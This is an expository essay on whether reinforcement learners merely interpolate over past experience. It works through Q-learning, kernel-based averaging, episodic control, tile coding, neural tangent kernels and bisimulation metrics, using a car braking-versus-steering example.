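# Reinforcement learning as interpolation over past actions and rewards, and its limits in novel situations

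## What a reinforcement learner records and what it must guess

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Unlike in supervised learning, the program isn't given examples with the correct answers. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play chess, Go and Atari video games, to control robots and to train language models. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) name two distinguishing features of the field: the learner searches by trial and error, and the reward for an action may come long after the action.

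Outside small problems, a reinforcement learner rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so most of its decisions rest on guesses. One account is that it interpolates, estimating the value of an action from what happened after similar actions in similar situations. If that is right, it should do well in situations close to its experience, but there is no particular reason to expect it to do well far from them. Judging this account requires being precise about what the learner stores and what it computes from that information.

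### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the learner is in a *state*, which in practice means the information it receives about its situation, and takes an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, a single number, and enters a new state. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Sutton and Barto give the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 each time its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

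The learner's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. From step *t* the return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1000 that arrives on the tenth step adds 387.4 to the return from the first.

A *value function* estimates the expected return. V(s) is the expected return if the learner follows its policy from state *s*. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. Q is more convenient for choosing actions, because the learner can pick the available action with the highest value without knowing how the world will respond.

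True values have to be consistent with each other. The second form of the return above already hints at this: today's return is the next reward plus a discounted copy of tomorrow's return. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\bigr],$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action *a*, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the world answers with next state *s′* and reward *r*. In words, the value of a state is the average, over everything that can happen next, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows.

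The learner has to estimate value, which is different from reward. Sutton and Barto compute the values for a five-by-five grid, with γ at 0.9 and a policy that moves north, south, east or west at random. The centre cell has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. A move from the centre earns no reward, so the equation gives 0.9 × (2.3 + 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.7) / 4, which is 0.675 and rounds to 0.7. Leaving another cell earns a reward of 10, but that cell's value is only 8.8, because the exit leads to a spot near the edge, where random moves often hit the wall and earn a reward of −1 each time.

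For a policy that always takes the best action, the average over actions becomes a maximum:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\,\bigr].$$

### Why "action–reward pairs" is the wrong description

In the simplest reinforcement learning problem, the *bandit*, the learner can be described as remembering pairs of actions and rewards. The problem is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The learner pulls one of a row of levers, collects a reward and then faces the same choice again, whichever lever it pulled. The value of a lever is its mean reward, and the obvious estimate is the average of the rewards it has given so far.

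Even here the record is uneven, because the learner only gets data on the levers it pulls. Sutton and Barto tested a learner that always pulled the lever with the highest average reward so far, using 2000 randomly generated problems with ten levers each. It found the best lever in only about a third of them. In the rest, the best lever had given low rewards on its first trials and the learner never went back to it. Learners that occasionally pulled a lever at random did better in the long run.

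If the best lever depends on the situation, the learner must also record the state. Course notes from MIT's *Reinforcement Learning* describe this as a contextual bandit, with a separate bandit problem for each state. Each action still earns one reward and has no later consequences.

In full reinforcement learning, the action also changes the state, and its consequences may be delayed. The same notes describe a robot that can step left for a reward of 1, or turn right into a ten-step hallway that gives no reward until the far end, where the reward is 1000. Either way, the robot then returns to its starting point. Suppose it recorded only states, actions and rewards, and averaged the rewards for each state and action. Turning right at the entrance would average 0 however many trips it made, so the robot would keep stepping left. Its records lack the *next state*, which links the entrance to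 the rest of the hallway.

Q-learning, one of the most widely used algorithms, uses all four items. After each step it takes the state *s*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the next state *s′*, and adjusts a single entry in a table of Q values:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr).$$

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. With α at 1, γ at 0.9 and a table that starts at zero, the first trip down the hallway sets the value of the last step to 1000 and changes nothing else. The second sets the step before it to 900, and the third sets the one before that to 810. The entrance gets its value, 387.4, only on the tenth trip. Until then, stepping left has a higher value in the table than turning right, even after the robot has collected the 1000 nine times.

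Each unit of experience consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Many systems store these records in a "replay buffer" and train on them repeatedly. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says the stored experience can train a policy, a value function and, optionally, a model of the world that predicts what an action will lead to. If reinforcement learning interpolates over past actions and rewards, it does so over these records and the returns that the learner works out from them.

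### Where a table runs out

The hallway is small enough for a table with one entry per state–action pair. On such a table, Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the true optimal values if the learning rate follows a suitable schedule and, more problematically, the learner visits every pair infinitely often.

An entry for something the learner has never experienced still contains a number, chosen by the programmer and often 0. This starting number can strongly affect behaviour. In one experiment on their ten-lever problems, Sutton and Barto set every starting estimate to +5, when the true values came from a normal distribution around 0 with variance 1. Every lever then gave less reward than its estimate, so even a learner that always took the highest estimate kept switching and soon tried them all. This is a good way to make the learner explore, but the +5 carried no information about any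 particular lever, and a 0 wouldn't have either.

A learner with ten levers can find the missing values by pulling them, but backgammon has about 10<sup>20</sup> states. If the state includes a continuous quantity such as speed, no table can list every case. In a finely divided table, speeds of 20.0 and 20.1 would occupy different rows, and experience at one speed would not change the entry for the other. In *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) lists the impossibility of fully exploring such large problems as one of the root causes of poor generalisation. Machado, in lecture slides for a course at the University of Alberta, says that because the learner may never see the same state twice, it has to generalise from earlier states that are "in some sense similar" to the present one. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which states are similar.

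The usual way to do this is *function approximation*, which replaces the table with an adjustable formula, such as a weighted sum of a few features of the state or a neural network. The formula typically has far fewer adjustable numbers (weights) than there are states, so states have to share weights. Kang explains in lecture slides from Seoul National University that changing one weight changes the estimates for many states, so an update at one state spreads to others. Kang adds that this makes learning potentially more powerful but also harder to manage and understand.

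A side effect of the sharing is that the formula returns a number for every input it can accept. A table that counts visits can at least show that a row is empty, but a formula fitted to experience at low speeds will also return a value at a very high speed. Unless the designer adds some measure of uncertainty, nothing in the output distinguishes a well-founded estimate from a guess.

### A car at 30 and at 120

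Consider a car whose controller can do one of two things when an obstacle appears: brake or steer. Its state is its speed and nothing else, so a wet road and a dry one give it the same input. It has tried each action once at each of two speeds, with these returns:

| Speed | Return after braking | Return after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 40 | 4 | 5 |

No return above 10 is possible in this task. The numbers are returns, so they already include later rewards. This removes the hallway's problem of delay and leaves only the problem of generalising.

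The controller's choice is easy at the speeds it has tried. It should brake at 20 and steer at 40, though steering is only slightly better there. It hasn't tried 30 or 120, so it must guess what to do at those speeds.

A table doesn't help with either question. If entries that were never updated contain 0, braking and steering have equal values at both speeds. A function approximator will give them different values. Some methods take a weighted average of the four stored returns, while others fit a line or curve through them and use its value at the new speed.

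The question about a speed of 120 is harder than the one about 30. The controller has experience at speeds on both sides of 30, though the better action changes somewhere between 20 and 40 and the records do not show where. A speed of 120 is three times the highest speed it has tried. The ceiling of 10 rules out any higher estimate there, but a lower estimate may also be wrong.

### The argument

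The suspicion that a reinforcement learner must fail in unfamiliar circumstances can now take the form of an argument with three premises.

1. All the learner's evidence about value lies in its recorded experience of actions and rewards.
2. The records that the learner treats as similar fix its estimate for an untried case.
3. In a novel situation, no record is similar in the respects that matter.

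Therefore the learner's choice in a novel situation has no support.

The conclusion is only that the learner's experience gives no reason to expect success. An unsupported choice can still be right, since a coin toss between two actions picks the better one half the time. Whether a car happens to steer well at 120 or crashes, the result would therefore neither refute the argument nor establish it.

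The premises need separate tests because each is open to a different kind of doubt. The first is well supported in theory. Korkmaz's definition of a reinforcement learning algorithm comes very close to it, allowing the current policy to depend only on the transitions observed so far. But the definition doesn't specify how the algorithm turns those transitions into a policy, and a designer can build a lot of knowledge into that step. The textbook chapter *RL with Generalization* (artint.info) notes that learners which generalise through features need more information about the domain than learners which receive only the states and the possible actions. If an engineer describes the car's state by its stopping distance instead of its speed, the controller starts with useful information that appears in none of its four records.

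That same choice of description also affects the second premise, which depends on what the controller "treats as similar". Its formula and training alone determine this, so two learners with identical records can give different estimates for 30 and very different ones for 120.

The third premise is true by definition if a novel situation is one that no past experience resembles in the respects that decide which action is best. This leaves open which situations are novel, and a state isn't necessarily novel just because the learner has never visited it. The controller has never driven at 30, yet its records at 20 and 40 may contain most of what it needs. Even 120 need not be novel in this sense. If the considerations that favour steering over braking at 40 simply grow stronger with speed, the old records are relevant at 120, but the controller cannot determine from four numbers whether those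 considerations do grow stronger.

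## Values as weighted averages of past experience

For one family of methods, the claim that reinforcement learning interpolates over past experience is literally true. To value an action, the learner takes its records of that action, weights each one by how similar its state is to the present state, and averages what followed. Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2016), in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate as

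$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,\bigl[\,r_i + \gamma V(s'_i)\,\bigr], \qquad w_i(s) = \frac{k(s, s_i)}{\sum_j k(s, s_j)}.$$

Both sums run over the recorded transitions with action *a*. Transition *i* started in state *s<sub>i</sub>*, gave the reward *r<sub>i</sub>* and ended in state *s′<sub>i</sub>*. The *kernel* *k* is large for similar states and falls towards zero as they grow further apart. No weight is negative, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one.

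### The car at 30

The car controller's four records (braking returned 10 at a speed of 20 and 4 at 40, steering 2 and 5) are already returns, so they can take the place of the bracket in the formula. A speed of 30 is equally far from 20 and from 40, so any kernel that depends only on the difference in speed gives each record a weight of one half:

$$Q(30, \text{brake}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 7, \qquad Q(30, \text{steer}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5 = 3.5.$$

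The controller brakes. An engineer might object that speed is the wrong scale, because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. Squaring the speeds 20, 30 and 40 gives 400, 900 and 1600, which puts 30 nearer to 20 than to 40. Weighting the records in inverse proportion to distance then gives 7/12 to the one at 20 and 5/12 to the one at 40. The estimate for braking rises to 7.5 and the one for steering falls to 3.25.

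The change does not affect the decision, and few changes would. If *w* is the weight on the records at 40, the estimate for braking is 10 − 6*w* and the estimate for steering is 2 + 3*w*, so steering has the higher estimate only when *w* is above 8/9. If the weight rises linearly from 0 at a speed of 20 to 1 at 40, the controller switches from braking to steering at a speed of about 37.8.

All these weightings use the same four numbers and depend on the assumption that the value at 30 lies between the values at 20 and 40, so their agreement is not evidence that braking is right at 30. Steering might return 9 at 30, if that speed is slow enough for the tyres to grip and fast enough to get clear of the obstacle, but no average of 2 and 5 can equal 9.

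### Why averaging settles down

In a full problem the learner doesn't know V(*s′<sub>i</sub>*) and must also estimate it. It starts with arbitrary values, applies the formula to every stored next state, takes the best action's estimate as the new V, and repeats. With some approximators this loop never converges. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved that it does converge for a wide class called *averagers*, whose estimates are weighted averages of stored values, with non-negative weights that sum to at most one. This class includes k-nearest-neighbour, which averages the *k* closest records.

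The learner's starting values matter less as it repeats its sweeps over the records. Suppose two copies of the learner share the same records but start from values that differ by at most 100 in any state. Each copy computes its targets by adding the rewards to γ times the values of the next states. The rewards are identical, so with γ at 0.9, matching targets differ by at most 90. Averaging the targets can't widen this gap, because a weighted average of differences that are all at most 90 is also at most 90. Choosing the best action can't widen it either, because the maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the number that changed most. The gap is therefore at most 90 after one sweep, at most 81 after two, and below 1 after 44.

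Written with T for the Bellman update, A for the averaging and ‖·‖ for the largest difference over all states, the argument is

$$\lVert A(TV) - A(TW) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert TV - TW \rVert \;\le\; \gamma\,\lVert V - W \rVert.$$

The first inequality makes A a *non-expansion*, and the second makes T a *contraction*. By a standard theorem about contractions, exactly one set of values satisfies the combined equation, and the loop approaches it from any starting point. The weights may depend on where the records lie, but they must not change with the values.

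A straight line fitted to the car's records fails the non-expansion test. At 120, the line through the returns at 20 and 40 equals five times the return at 40 minus four times the return at 20. An error of 1 in the return at 40 therefore becomes an error of 5 at 120, and a discount of 0.9 reduces it only to 4.5.

### The exact solution of a different problem

An averager usually settles on values that differ from the true ones. Gordon showed that an approximate algorithm for one environment is an exact algorithm for a different environment, so these values are the exact solution for that second environment.

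Weights that are non-negative and sum to one can serve as probabilities, and Barreto and colleagues describe the environment that results. Its only states are the next states in the learner's records. Taking action *a* in state *s* means drawing record *i* of that action with probability *w<sub>i</sub>*(*s*), collecting its reward and moving to its next state. In this environment, braking at 30 is equally likely to produce the reward and next state recorded for braking at 20 or those recorded for braking at 40. The learner finds the best possible policy for this environment.

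How well that policy does in the real environment depends on how closely the lottery resembles that environment. Suppose a robot has records from both sides of a thin wall, and its kernel weights them by straight-line distance. When the robot estimates values near the wall, records from just across it will get nearly full weight, so the substitute environment lets the robot pass through the wall. Gordon's proof still applies, so the robot's values will converge, but the resulting plan may send it into the wall.

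*Multidimensional Triangulation and Interpolation for Reinforcement Learning* (Davies, 1996) shows that averaging stored values can be useful. In one task, a simulated car must back up a steep hill to gain speed and then park near the top. Davies stored values at the points of a grid over position and velocity. One version used the value of the nearest grid cell, and another interpolated by averaging the four surrounding grid points. With interpolation, a 21 by 21 grid did at least as well as a 301 by 301 grid without it, which has about 200 times as many points. On a two-link robot arm that has to swing itself upwards, a Q-learner without interpolation took over 27,000 steps per trial, about as many as a controller that acts at random. With interpolation on the same grid, it took 1,529.

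### What more data adds

Convergence does not guarantee good value estimates, since a learner that gave every action a value of zero would also converge. Ormoneit and Sen (2002), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their kernel method is also *consistent*, meaning that its policy approaches the optimal one as data accumulate. As Barreto and colleagues state the theorem, the probability of choosing a suboptimal action goes to zero if the number of records for every action grows without limit and the width of the kernel shrinks at a suitable rate. The width has to shrink because a wide kernel mixes in records from dissimilar states, but if it shrinks too fast, each average includes too few records to smooth out chance.

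Ormoneit and Sen contrast this with value estimates from neural networks, which lack the property. No method could learn the best action in a region from which it has no records, so the theorem assumes that the data eventually fill the whole state space. It therefore supports averaging where experience is dense, but it doesn't cover novel situations, where there is no experience to average.

Ormoneit and Sen also found that every approach to estimating a value function is biased, and that the bias is typically larger than in a comparable regression problem, where the targets don't depend on the estimates. In reinforcement learning, each value estimate is computed from other estimates, so small errors can add up. If averaging shifts each target by up to 1, the final values can be wrong by up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

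The learners described so far could work repeatedly through a fixed set of records or a known model. *Online Fitted Reinforcement Learning* (Gordon, 1995) extends the same techniques to a learner that must gather its data by acting. *Interpolation-based Q-learning* (Szepesvari and Smart, 2004) covers a version of Q-learning that updates local estimates incrementally in a continuous state space. It proves that this version converges with probability one if the approximator satisfies certain interpolation conditions. The values it converges to, however, depend on the approximator and on the *stationary distribution* of the exploration policy, which is the share of time the policy spends in each part of the state space in the long run.

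Two learners that interpolate can end up with different values because one spent more time at high speeds, which gave those records more influence on the estimates they share with neighbouring states. The values that Q-learning on a table converges to don't depend on how often the learner visits each state-action pair, as long as it keeps visiting all of them. Szepesvari and Smart also describe a variant of interpolating Q-learning that converges to the optimal Q.

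Computing time also limits the kernel method, because one sweep takes time proportional to the square of the number of transitions. Ten times as much experience therefore takes a hundred times as long to process. Barreto and colleagues reduce this by routing every transition through a fixed number of artificial states, which gives a small environment whose size doesn't grow with the data. Computing time then rises only in proportion to the number of transitions. Their version learned to balance poles, schedule HIV drugs and suppress epileptic seizures in tasks based on real-world data, and on several problems it outperformed established methods that learn from fixed records.

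### Looking up similar moments in Atari games

Episodic control applies averaging over memories to video games. The controller in *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) keeps a growing table of the highest return it has obtained after taking each action in each state. To estimate an action's value, it uses the stored return if the present state is in the table. Otherwise, it averages the returns of the nearest stored states, 11 of them in the Atari experiments. It then takes the action with the highest value.

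Keeping the highest return makes learning fast, since one lucky success can change behaviour. Blundell and colleagues point out that it also makes the controller unsuitable for environments with much randomness. An action that gives a reward of 10 once in a hundred tries and −1 otherwise has an average reward of −0.89, but after the first reward of 10 its entry is 10 and can never fall.

The controller learned faster at first than the neural-network methods of the time on five Atari games. It is less clear how much of this was due to interpolation, because Atari games are deterministic and the program often met exactly the same state again, where it could reuse a stored value without generalising. Blundell and colleagues report exact matches for about 10% of state–action pairs in Frostbite and River Raid, 45% in Space Invaders, 50% in Ms. Pac-Man and 60% in Q*bert.

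The experiments in Labyrinth, a three-dimensional maze, are a better test of averaging, since fewer than 0.1% of pairs matched exactly. In one level the program had to collect apples and avoid lemons. In fewer than 3 million frames, the episodic controller reached a performance that took A3C, a neural-network method that learns a policy and a value function together, more than 40 million. In a maze with one apple and three lemons at its ends, A3C never achieved an average reward above zero, but the episodic controller did after 20 to 30 million frames.

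Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) replaced the plain average with the kernel formula, applied to the 50 nearest memories, in *Neural Episodic Control*. They also trained a neural network to convert each screen into a list of numbers used to measure similarity. Each stored value combines up to 100 steps of actual rewards with an estimate of the rewards after that. Each estimate is still a weighted average, but training keeps changing the similarities along with the values, so Gordon's convergence proof no longer applies to the whole system.

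They tested the program on 57 Atari games. The scores below are medians across games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human level (DeepMind, 2020). DQN is a neural network trained by Q-learning, and its "prioritised" version replays the more informative records more often.

| Frames of play | Pritzel and colleagues | Blundell and colleagues | Prioritised DQN | Original DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
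| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −2.4% | −0.7% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 22.4% | 15.7% |
| 20 million | 72.0% | 55.9% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 89.0% | 52.7% |

Averaging over memories had a large early lead but lost it by 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play. By then, its mean score, which a few very high-scoring games can dominate, was lower than those of all five neural-network methods in the comparison. On some games, other methods also overtook the controller built by Blundell and colleagues, who suggest that this happens because episodes last longer and bring relatively less new experience as the program improves, while a neural network can apply what it has learned to situations that are not close neighbours. This explanation fits the scores, but the experiments don't separate these effects from those of other differences between the programs, such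 as the limit on how many memories they keep.

These results are now out of date. Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020, scored above the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. Later work on episodic control pays more attention to how the program represents a state. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025), for example, adds a language model that supplies semantic detail about the situation.

A learner can average over actions as well as values. In *Improved Memories Learning*, Varoli, Novati and colleagues (2020) stored each past decision together with a slightly improved version of it, shifted in the direction that the later rewards favoured. They used a neural network only to identify which memories were similar to the present state, and the program acted on an average of the improved decisions in those memories. In preliminary tests, the method did better than a standard policy-learning method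 on a problem with two state variables and roughly as well on one with 17. Varoli and colleagues meant it as a baseline. If a more elaborate system can't beat it on some task, there is little reason to think that system understands the task's structure.

### The price of the guarantee

An averager whose weights sum to one can't give an estimate outside the range of its targets. The restriction on the weights keeps the loop stable, but it also means the car controller can never give steering a value above 5 or braking a value below 4, whatever the speed. If steering keeps getting better at speeds above 40, the controller will underestimate its value there until it has tried steering at those speeds.

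The limit is looser when the targets themselves contain estimates. Suppose a robot once went from A to B, turned left there and received no reward. On another trip it started at C, reached B, turned right and received a reward of 10. It has never gone from A to the reward, but the kernel method combines parts of the two trips and gives going from A to B a value of 9, which is 0.9 times the value of B. The episodic controller of Blundell and colleagues stores whole returns, so its entry for going from A to B stays at 0 until the robot makes that trip again. If some other action at A once returned 1, the controller will repeat that action and may never find the better route. "Interpolation over past rewards" therefore describes the episodic controller better than it describes the kernel method, which interpolates over transitions and can recombine them.

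The number of dimensions is a harder limit. With 21 points along each axis, a grid has 441 points for two state variables, 194,481 for four and almost 86 million for six. The number of scattered records must grow at a similar rate if every state is to have one nearby. Looking up a value on the grid also takes more computation, as Davies notes, because ordinary linear interpolation averages the 2<sup>d</sup> corners of the surrounding box in *d* dimensions. Dividing the box differently reduces this to *d* + 1 corners, but the learner still has to store just as many values. An Atari screen has 7,056 pixels even after shrinking, but averaging can work there because play reaches only a tiny part of the possible screens and the programs compress each screen before comparing it with others. In a thesis on the wider problem, *Approximate Solutions to Markov Decision Processes*, Gordon (1999) looks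 for a middle ground between methods too simple to scale and methods too complicated to analyse.

The car at 120 is far from every record, but the kernel formula still returns a weighted average. A Gaussian kernel with a width of 10 gives the record at 40 a raw similarity of about 10<sup>−14</sup>, and the one at 20 even less. Dividing by the sum of the similarities removes the information about how small they are and gives the record at 40 practically all the weight. The controller therefore estimates 4 for braking and 5 for steering, the two returns it recorded at 40, so it steers.

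Pritzel and colleagues avoided the Gaussian kernel because it puts nearly all the weight on one neighbour when all of them are far away. They chose a kernel whose weights fall off more slowly, in proportion to one over the squared distance. At a speed of 120, it gives the record at 20 a weight of 0.39 and the one at 40 a weight of 0.61. The estimates become 6.3 for braking and 3.8 for steering, so this controller brakes. Its estimate for braking is also higher at 120 than at 40, and climbs towards 7 as the speed rises further. The two kernels give identical estimates at 30 but lead to opposite actions at 120, and the four records aren't enough to determine which action is right.

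A designer can keep the information about distance by adding a small constant, such as 0.01, to the sum in the divisor. With the Gaussian kernel, this barely changes the estimates at 30, where braking drops from 7 to 6.9. At 120 the weights sum to almost 0, which the definition of an averager allows, and both estimates fall to about 0. The designer can also assign the missing weight to a default value other than 0. A low default makes the learner avoid unfamiliar states, and a high one makes it seek them out. But if braking and steering have the same default, the estimates still give the controller no basis for choosing between them at 120.

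## What makes two situations similar to the learner

In the averaging methods, a designer chooses the kernel, but most reinforcement learners have no explicit kernel. They adjust the weights of a formula, and they treat two situations as similar to the extent that training on one changes the estimate for the other. The argument's second premise, that the records a learner treats as similar determine its estimate for an untried case, therefore depends on how much each update changes the estimates for other situations.

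### Counting shared tiles

The spread is easiest to calculate in *tile coding*, an older form of function approximation. The designer covers the state space with several grids, or "tilings", each shifted slightly from the last, and gives every tile a weight. A state falls in one tile of each tiling, and its estimate is the sum of those tiles' weights.

Suppose the car controller uses 8 tilings, with separate weights for braking and steering that all start at 0. Each tile covers a speed range of 40, and each tiling is shifted by 5 from the last. Two speeds that are 10 apart then share 6 of their 8 tiles, and speeds 40 or more apart share none. The controller brakes at 40 and gets a return of 4. Its estimate was 0, so the error is 4. With a step size of 0.5/8, the braking weight of each of the 8 tiles at that speed rises by 0.25, which raises the estimate for braking at 40 by 2. The estimate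 at 30 rises by 1.5 because it shares 6 of those tiles, and the estimate at 120 does not change because it shares none.

If the controller trains repeatedly on all four records, it eventually fits them exactly. At a speed of 30, it then estimates 7 for braking and 3.5 for steering, the same values a kernel average gave. But tile coding does not average returns, so its estimates can fall outside their range. At a speed of 60, the estimate for braking settles at −0.67, lower than either of the returns it came from. The high return at 20 raises the weights of the tiles that 20 and 40 share, so the weights of 40's other tiles must fall to compensate, and 60 shares four of those tiles.

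Tile width makes a large difference. With tiles that cover a range of 8, shifted by 1, the speed of 30 would share no tiles with 20 or 40, so both of its estimates would stay at 0. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off for designers. In earlier experiments on simple control problems, methods that spread updates only weakly, such as tables and tile coding, learned faster and more stably, but this weak spreading also limits what they can carry over to new states.

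### The same calculation for a neural network

A neural network has no tiles to count, but its *gradient* does the same job. The gradient of Q(s, a) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the estimate would change if that weight alone changed. An update at (s, a) moves every weight in proportion to its entry. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, work out what this does to the estimate for some other pair (s̄, ā):

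$$\Delta Q(\bar s, \bar a) \;\approx\; \alpha\,\delta\; \nabla Q(\bar s, \bar a)\cdot\nabla Q(s, a).$$

Here α is the step size and δ is the error at (s, a). The last factor is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. It acts as a kernel, which researchers call the *neural tangent kernel*. In tile coding, the gradient has a 1 for every tile the state falls in and a 0 for the rest, so the inner product is the number of shared tiles. This gives 0.5/8 × 4 × 6 = 1.5, as before.

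This kind of similarity doesn't always decrease with distance. Suppose the controller fits a straight line, with one weight for the slope and one for the intercept. The gradient at any speed is then (speed, 1). The inner product of the gradient at 40 with itself is 1601, and its inner product with the gradient at 120 is 4801, so a correction at 40 changes the estimate at 120 about three times as much as the estimate at 40. With tile coding, the same correction didn't change the estimate at 120.

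The formula is exact for straight lines and tiles, and the kernel never changes. For a neural network, the formula holds only for small steps, and the kernel changes as the network learns because the gradients depend on the current weights.

Achiam and colleagues also point out that if a state–action pair is missing from the data, the learner never corrects its estimate directly, and the estimate changes only when updates to other pairs spread to it. This is very close to the second premise. The estimate for an untried action is its starting value plus whatever has spread to it from the actions the learner did try.

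### Is every network a kernel machine?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, added up these small changes over a whole training run and used the resulting theorem to argue that deep networks predict in much the same way as a *kernel machine*. A kernel machine compares a new case *x* with every stored example *x<sub>i</sub>*, multiplies each similarity by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results.

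The proof takes three steps. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss is a sum over examples, so the change in the prediction for *x* is also a sum over examples, in which example *i* contributes its loss derivative times the inner product of the gradients at *x* and *x<sub>i</sub>*. Summing over the training run, with steps small enough to treat as a continuous path, gives

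$$y(x) = y_0(x) - \sum_i \int L'_i(t)\, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt,$$

where *y*<sub>0</sub> is the untrained network's prediction, *L′<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the loss derivative for example *i* at time *t*, and *K<sub>t</sub>* is the tangent kernel at that time. Domingos then rewrites each term as a coefficient *a<sub>i</sub>* times the *path kernel*, which is the total of *K<sub>t</sub>* over the run. The result has the form of a kernel machine. The same addition works for Q-learning, with the errors δ in place of the loss derivatives.

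Domingos concludes from this that a network's weights are its training examples laid on top of one another, and that gradient descent only selects from features the architecture already fixes, without discovering new representations. He thinks this also explains why a network's performance can drop quickly as a new case moves away from the nearest training example.

In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are fixed numbers, but here they depend on *x*, as Domingos concedes in a remark after the proof. This is the weak point, because the path kernel alone doesn't determine how a record changes an estimate. Suppose training takes two steps with a step size of 1, and one record has an error of 4 at the first step and, after an overshoot, −1 at the second. Case A has a similarity of 1 to the record during the first step and 0 during the second, and case B has the reverse. Both have a total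 similarity of 1 over the run, but the record raises the estimate for A by 4 and lowers the estimate for B by 1.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence difficult to interpret and add that the coefficients can be negative. They argue that the proof's exact result is that the network's *rate of change* at each moment is a kernel machine. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, describe the finished network as an ensemble of kernel machines, one for each training step, with no single kernel to analyse.

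Attempts to recover a single kernel have had some success. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) derives fixed coefficients by assuming that no example's loss derivative changes sign during training, though Bell and colleagues dispute that this assumption is enough. Their own exact result covers classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, whose derivative stays constant. Value learning falls outside that result because it usually minimises a squared error, whose derivative is the error itself, which changes at every step and changes sign whenever an estimate overshoots.

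The kernel does stay fixed in one theoretical case, an infinitely wide network. Guo, He and Morel (2026) note in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that real networks far outperform the fixed kernels of their untrained versions, which suggests that the changes in the kernel are useful. Guo, He and Morel also extend the theorem to the training methods people actually use, with random batches of data and optimisers such as Adam. The expected prediction is still a sum over training examples, but the similarities also depend on the optimiser.

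So the second premise holds only in a weaker form. A network's estimate for a new case is a starting value plus contributions from past errors, but the size of those contributions depends on the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and the order of training as well as on the records. The theorem also doesn't show that a learner must fail far from its data. A straight line is a kernel machine by this definition, and a line fitted to a linear relationship is right at any distance. Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave can be close together in gradient space however far apart they lie. Courtois and colleagues trained networks on tasks of increasing difficulty. The networks solved the simplest tasks perfectly, but on a harder one, recovering a shape from its outline, they failed on examples that differed too much from the training set.

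### Similar looks and similar consequences

A learner should treat two situations alike when the same actions have the same consequences in both. Situations can look similar or be close together without meeting this condition, as the thin wall example showed.

*Bisimulation* defines equal consequences precisely. Computer scientists developed it around 1980 to decide when two processes behave identically, and *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces how others extended it to problems with chance and rewards. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. This definition refers to itself, so more than one grouping of states can satisfy it, and researchers use the largest.

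Exact bisimulation is fragile. If one state pays 1 and its twin pays 1.001, they are no longer bisimilar, and the definition treats them as no more alike than two states that pay 1 and 1000. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) gives this as the reason for using a distance instead. A common version of the distance between states *s* and *u* is

$$d(s,u) = \max_a \Bigl[\,\bigl|R(s,a)-R(u,a)\bigr| + \gamma\, W_d\bigl(P(s,a),\,P(u,a)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

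where R is the expected reward, P is the distribution of next states, and W<sub>d</sub> is the smallest average distance, measured by *d* itself, over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Bisimilar states are at distance 0, and the optimal values of two states never differ by more than *d*.

Suppose there are two copies of the earlier ten-step hallway, one red and one blue. The robot can only walk forward, and both hallways lead back to the same starting point. Corresponding positions are at distance 0 despite the different colours. If the reward at the end of the blue hallway is 900 instead of 1000, the two last positions are 100 apart. The two entrances are 38.7 apart, because the difference in reward is nine steps away and is discounted at each step. The entrance and the last position of the red hallway may look identical to a camera, but they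 are at least 1000 apart, because the next step gives no reward from the entrance and a reward of 1000 from the last position.

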